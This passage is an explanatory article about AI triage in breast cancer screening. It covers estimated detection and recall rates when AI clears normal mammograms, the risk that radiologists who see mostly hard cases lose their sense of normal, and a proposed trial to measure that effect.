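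Eisemann and colleagues estimated the results if the AI alone had cleared the 59% of examinations it labelled normal. Compared with screening without AI, cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher, rather than the actual 17.6%, and 15% fewer women would have been recalled. Only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group were in examinations labelled normal. The estimate assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining 41% of examinations exactly as they did when they read all of them.

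Radiologists who read mostly high-risk mammograms might judge them better, because cancers would be more common among them, as they were in the Swedish high-risk list. But a radiologist who rarely sees an ordinary mammogram may gradually lose their sense of what is normal. In Scotland, people rejected more than half of the AI's extra alarms because the breast had not changed notably since the last mammogram, and judging that requires experience of harmless variation.

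Hard cases also don't always contain many targets. Of the 8,732 cases that the British arbiters settled, 8,148 had no cancer. The arbiters had to find the few real cancers among many false alarms, and most said afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" the AI. Work like this could lead people to dismiss the AI's alarms too quickly, though the study did not test whether the arbiters became more dismissive over time.

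A change in people's accuracy would also undermine the rule that sends them the cases. If a company estimates its accountant's accuracy from a normal mix of claims, the estimate may no longer hold once the accountant sees only difficult claims, such as those with faded receipts or unusual meals. A trial could give two groups of reviewers the same hard cases, add easy cases for only one group, and compare the groups' accuracy after several months.
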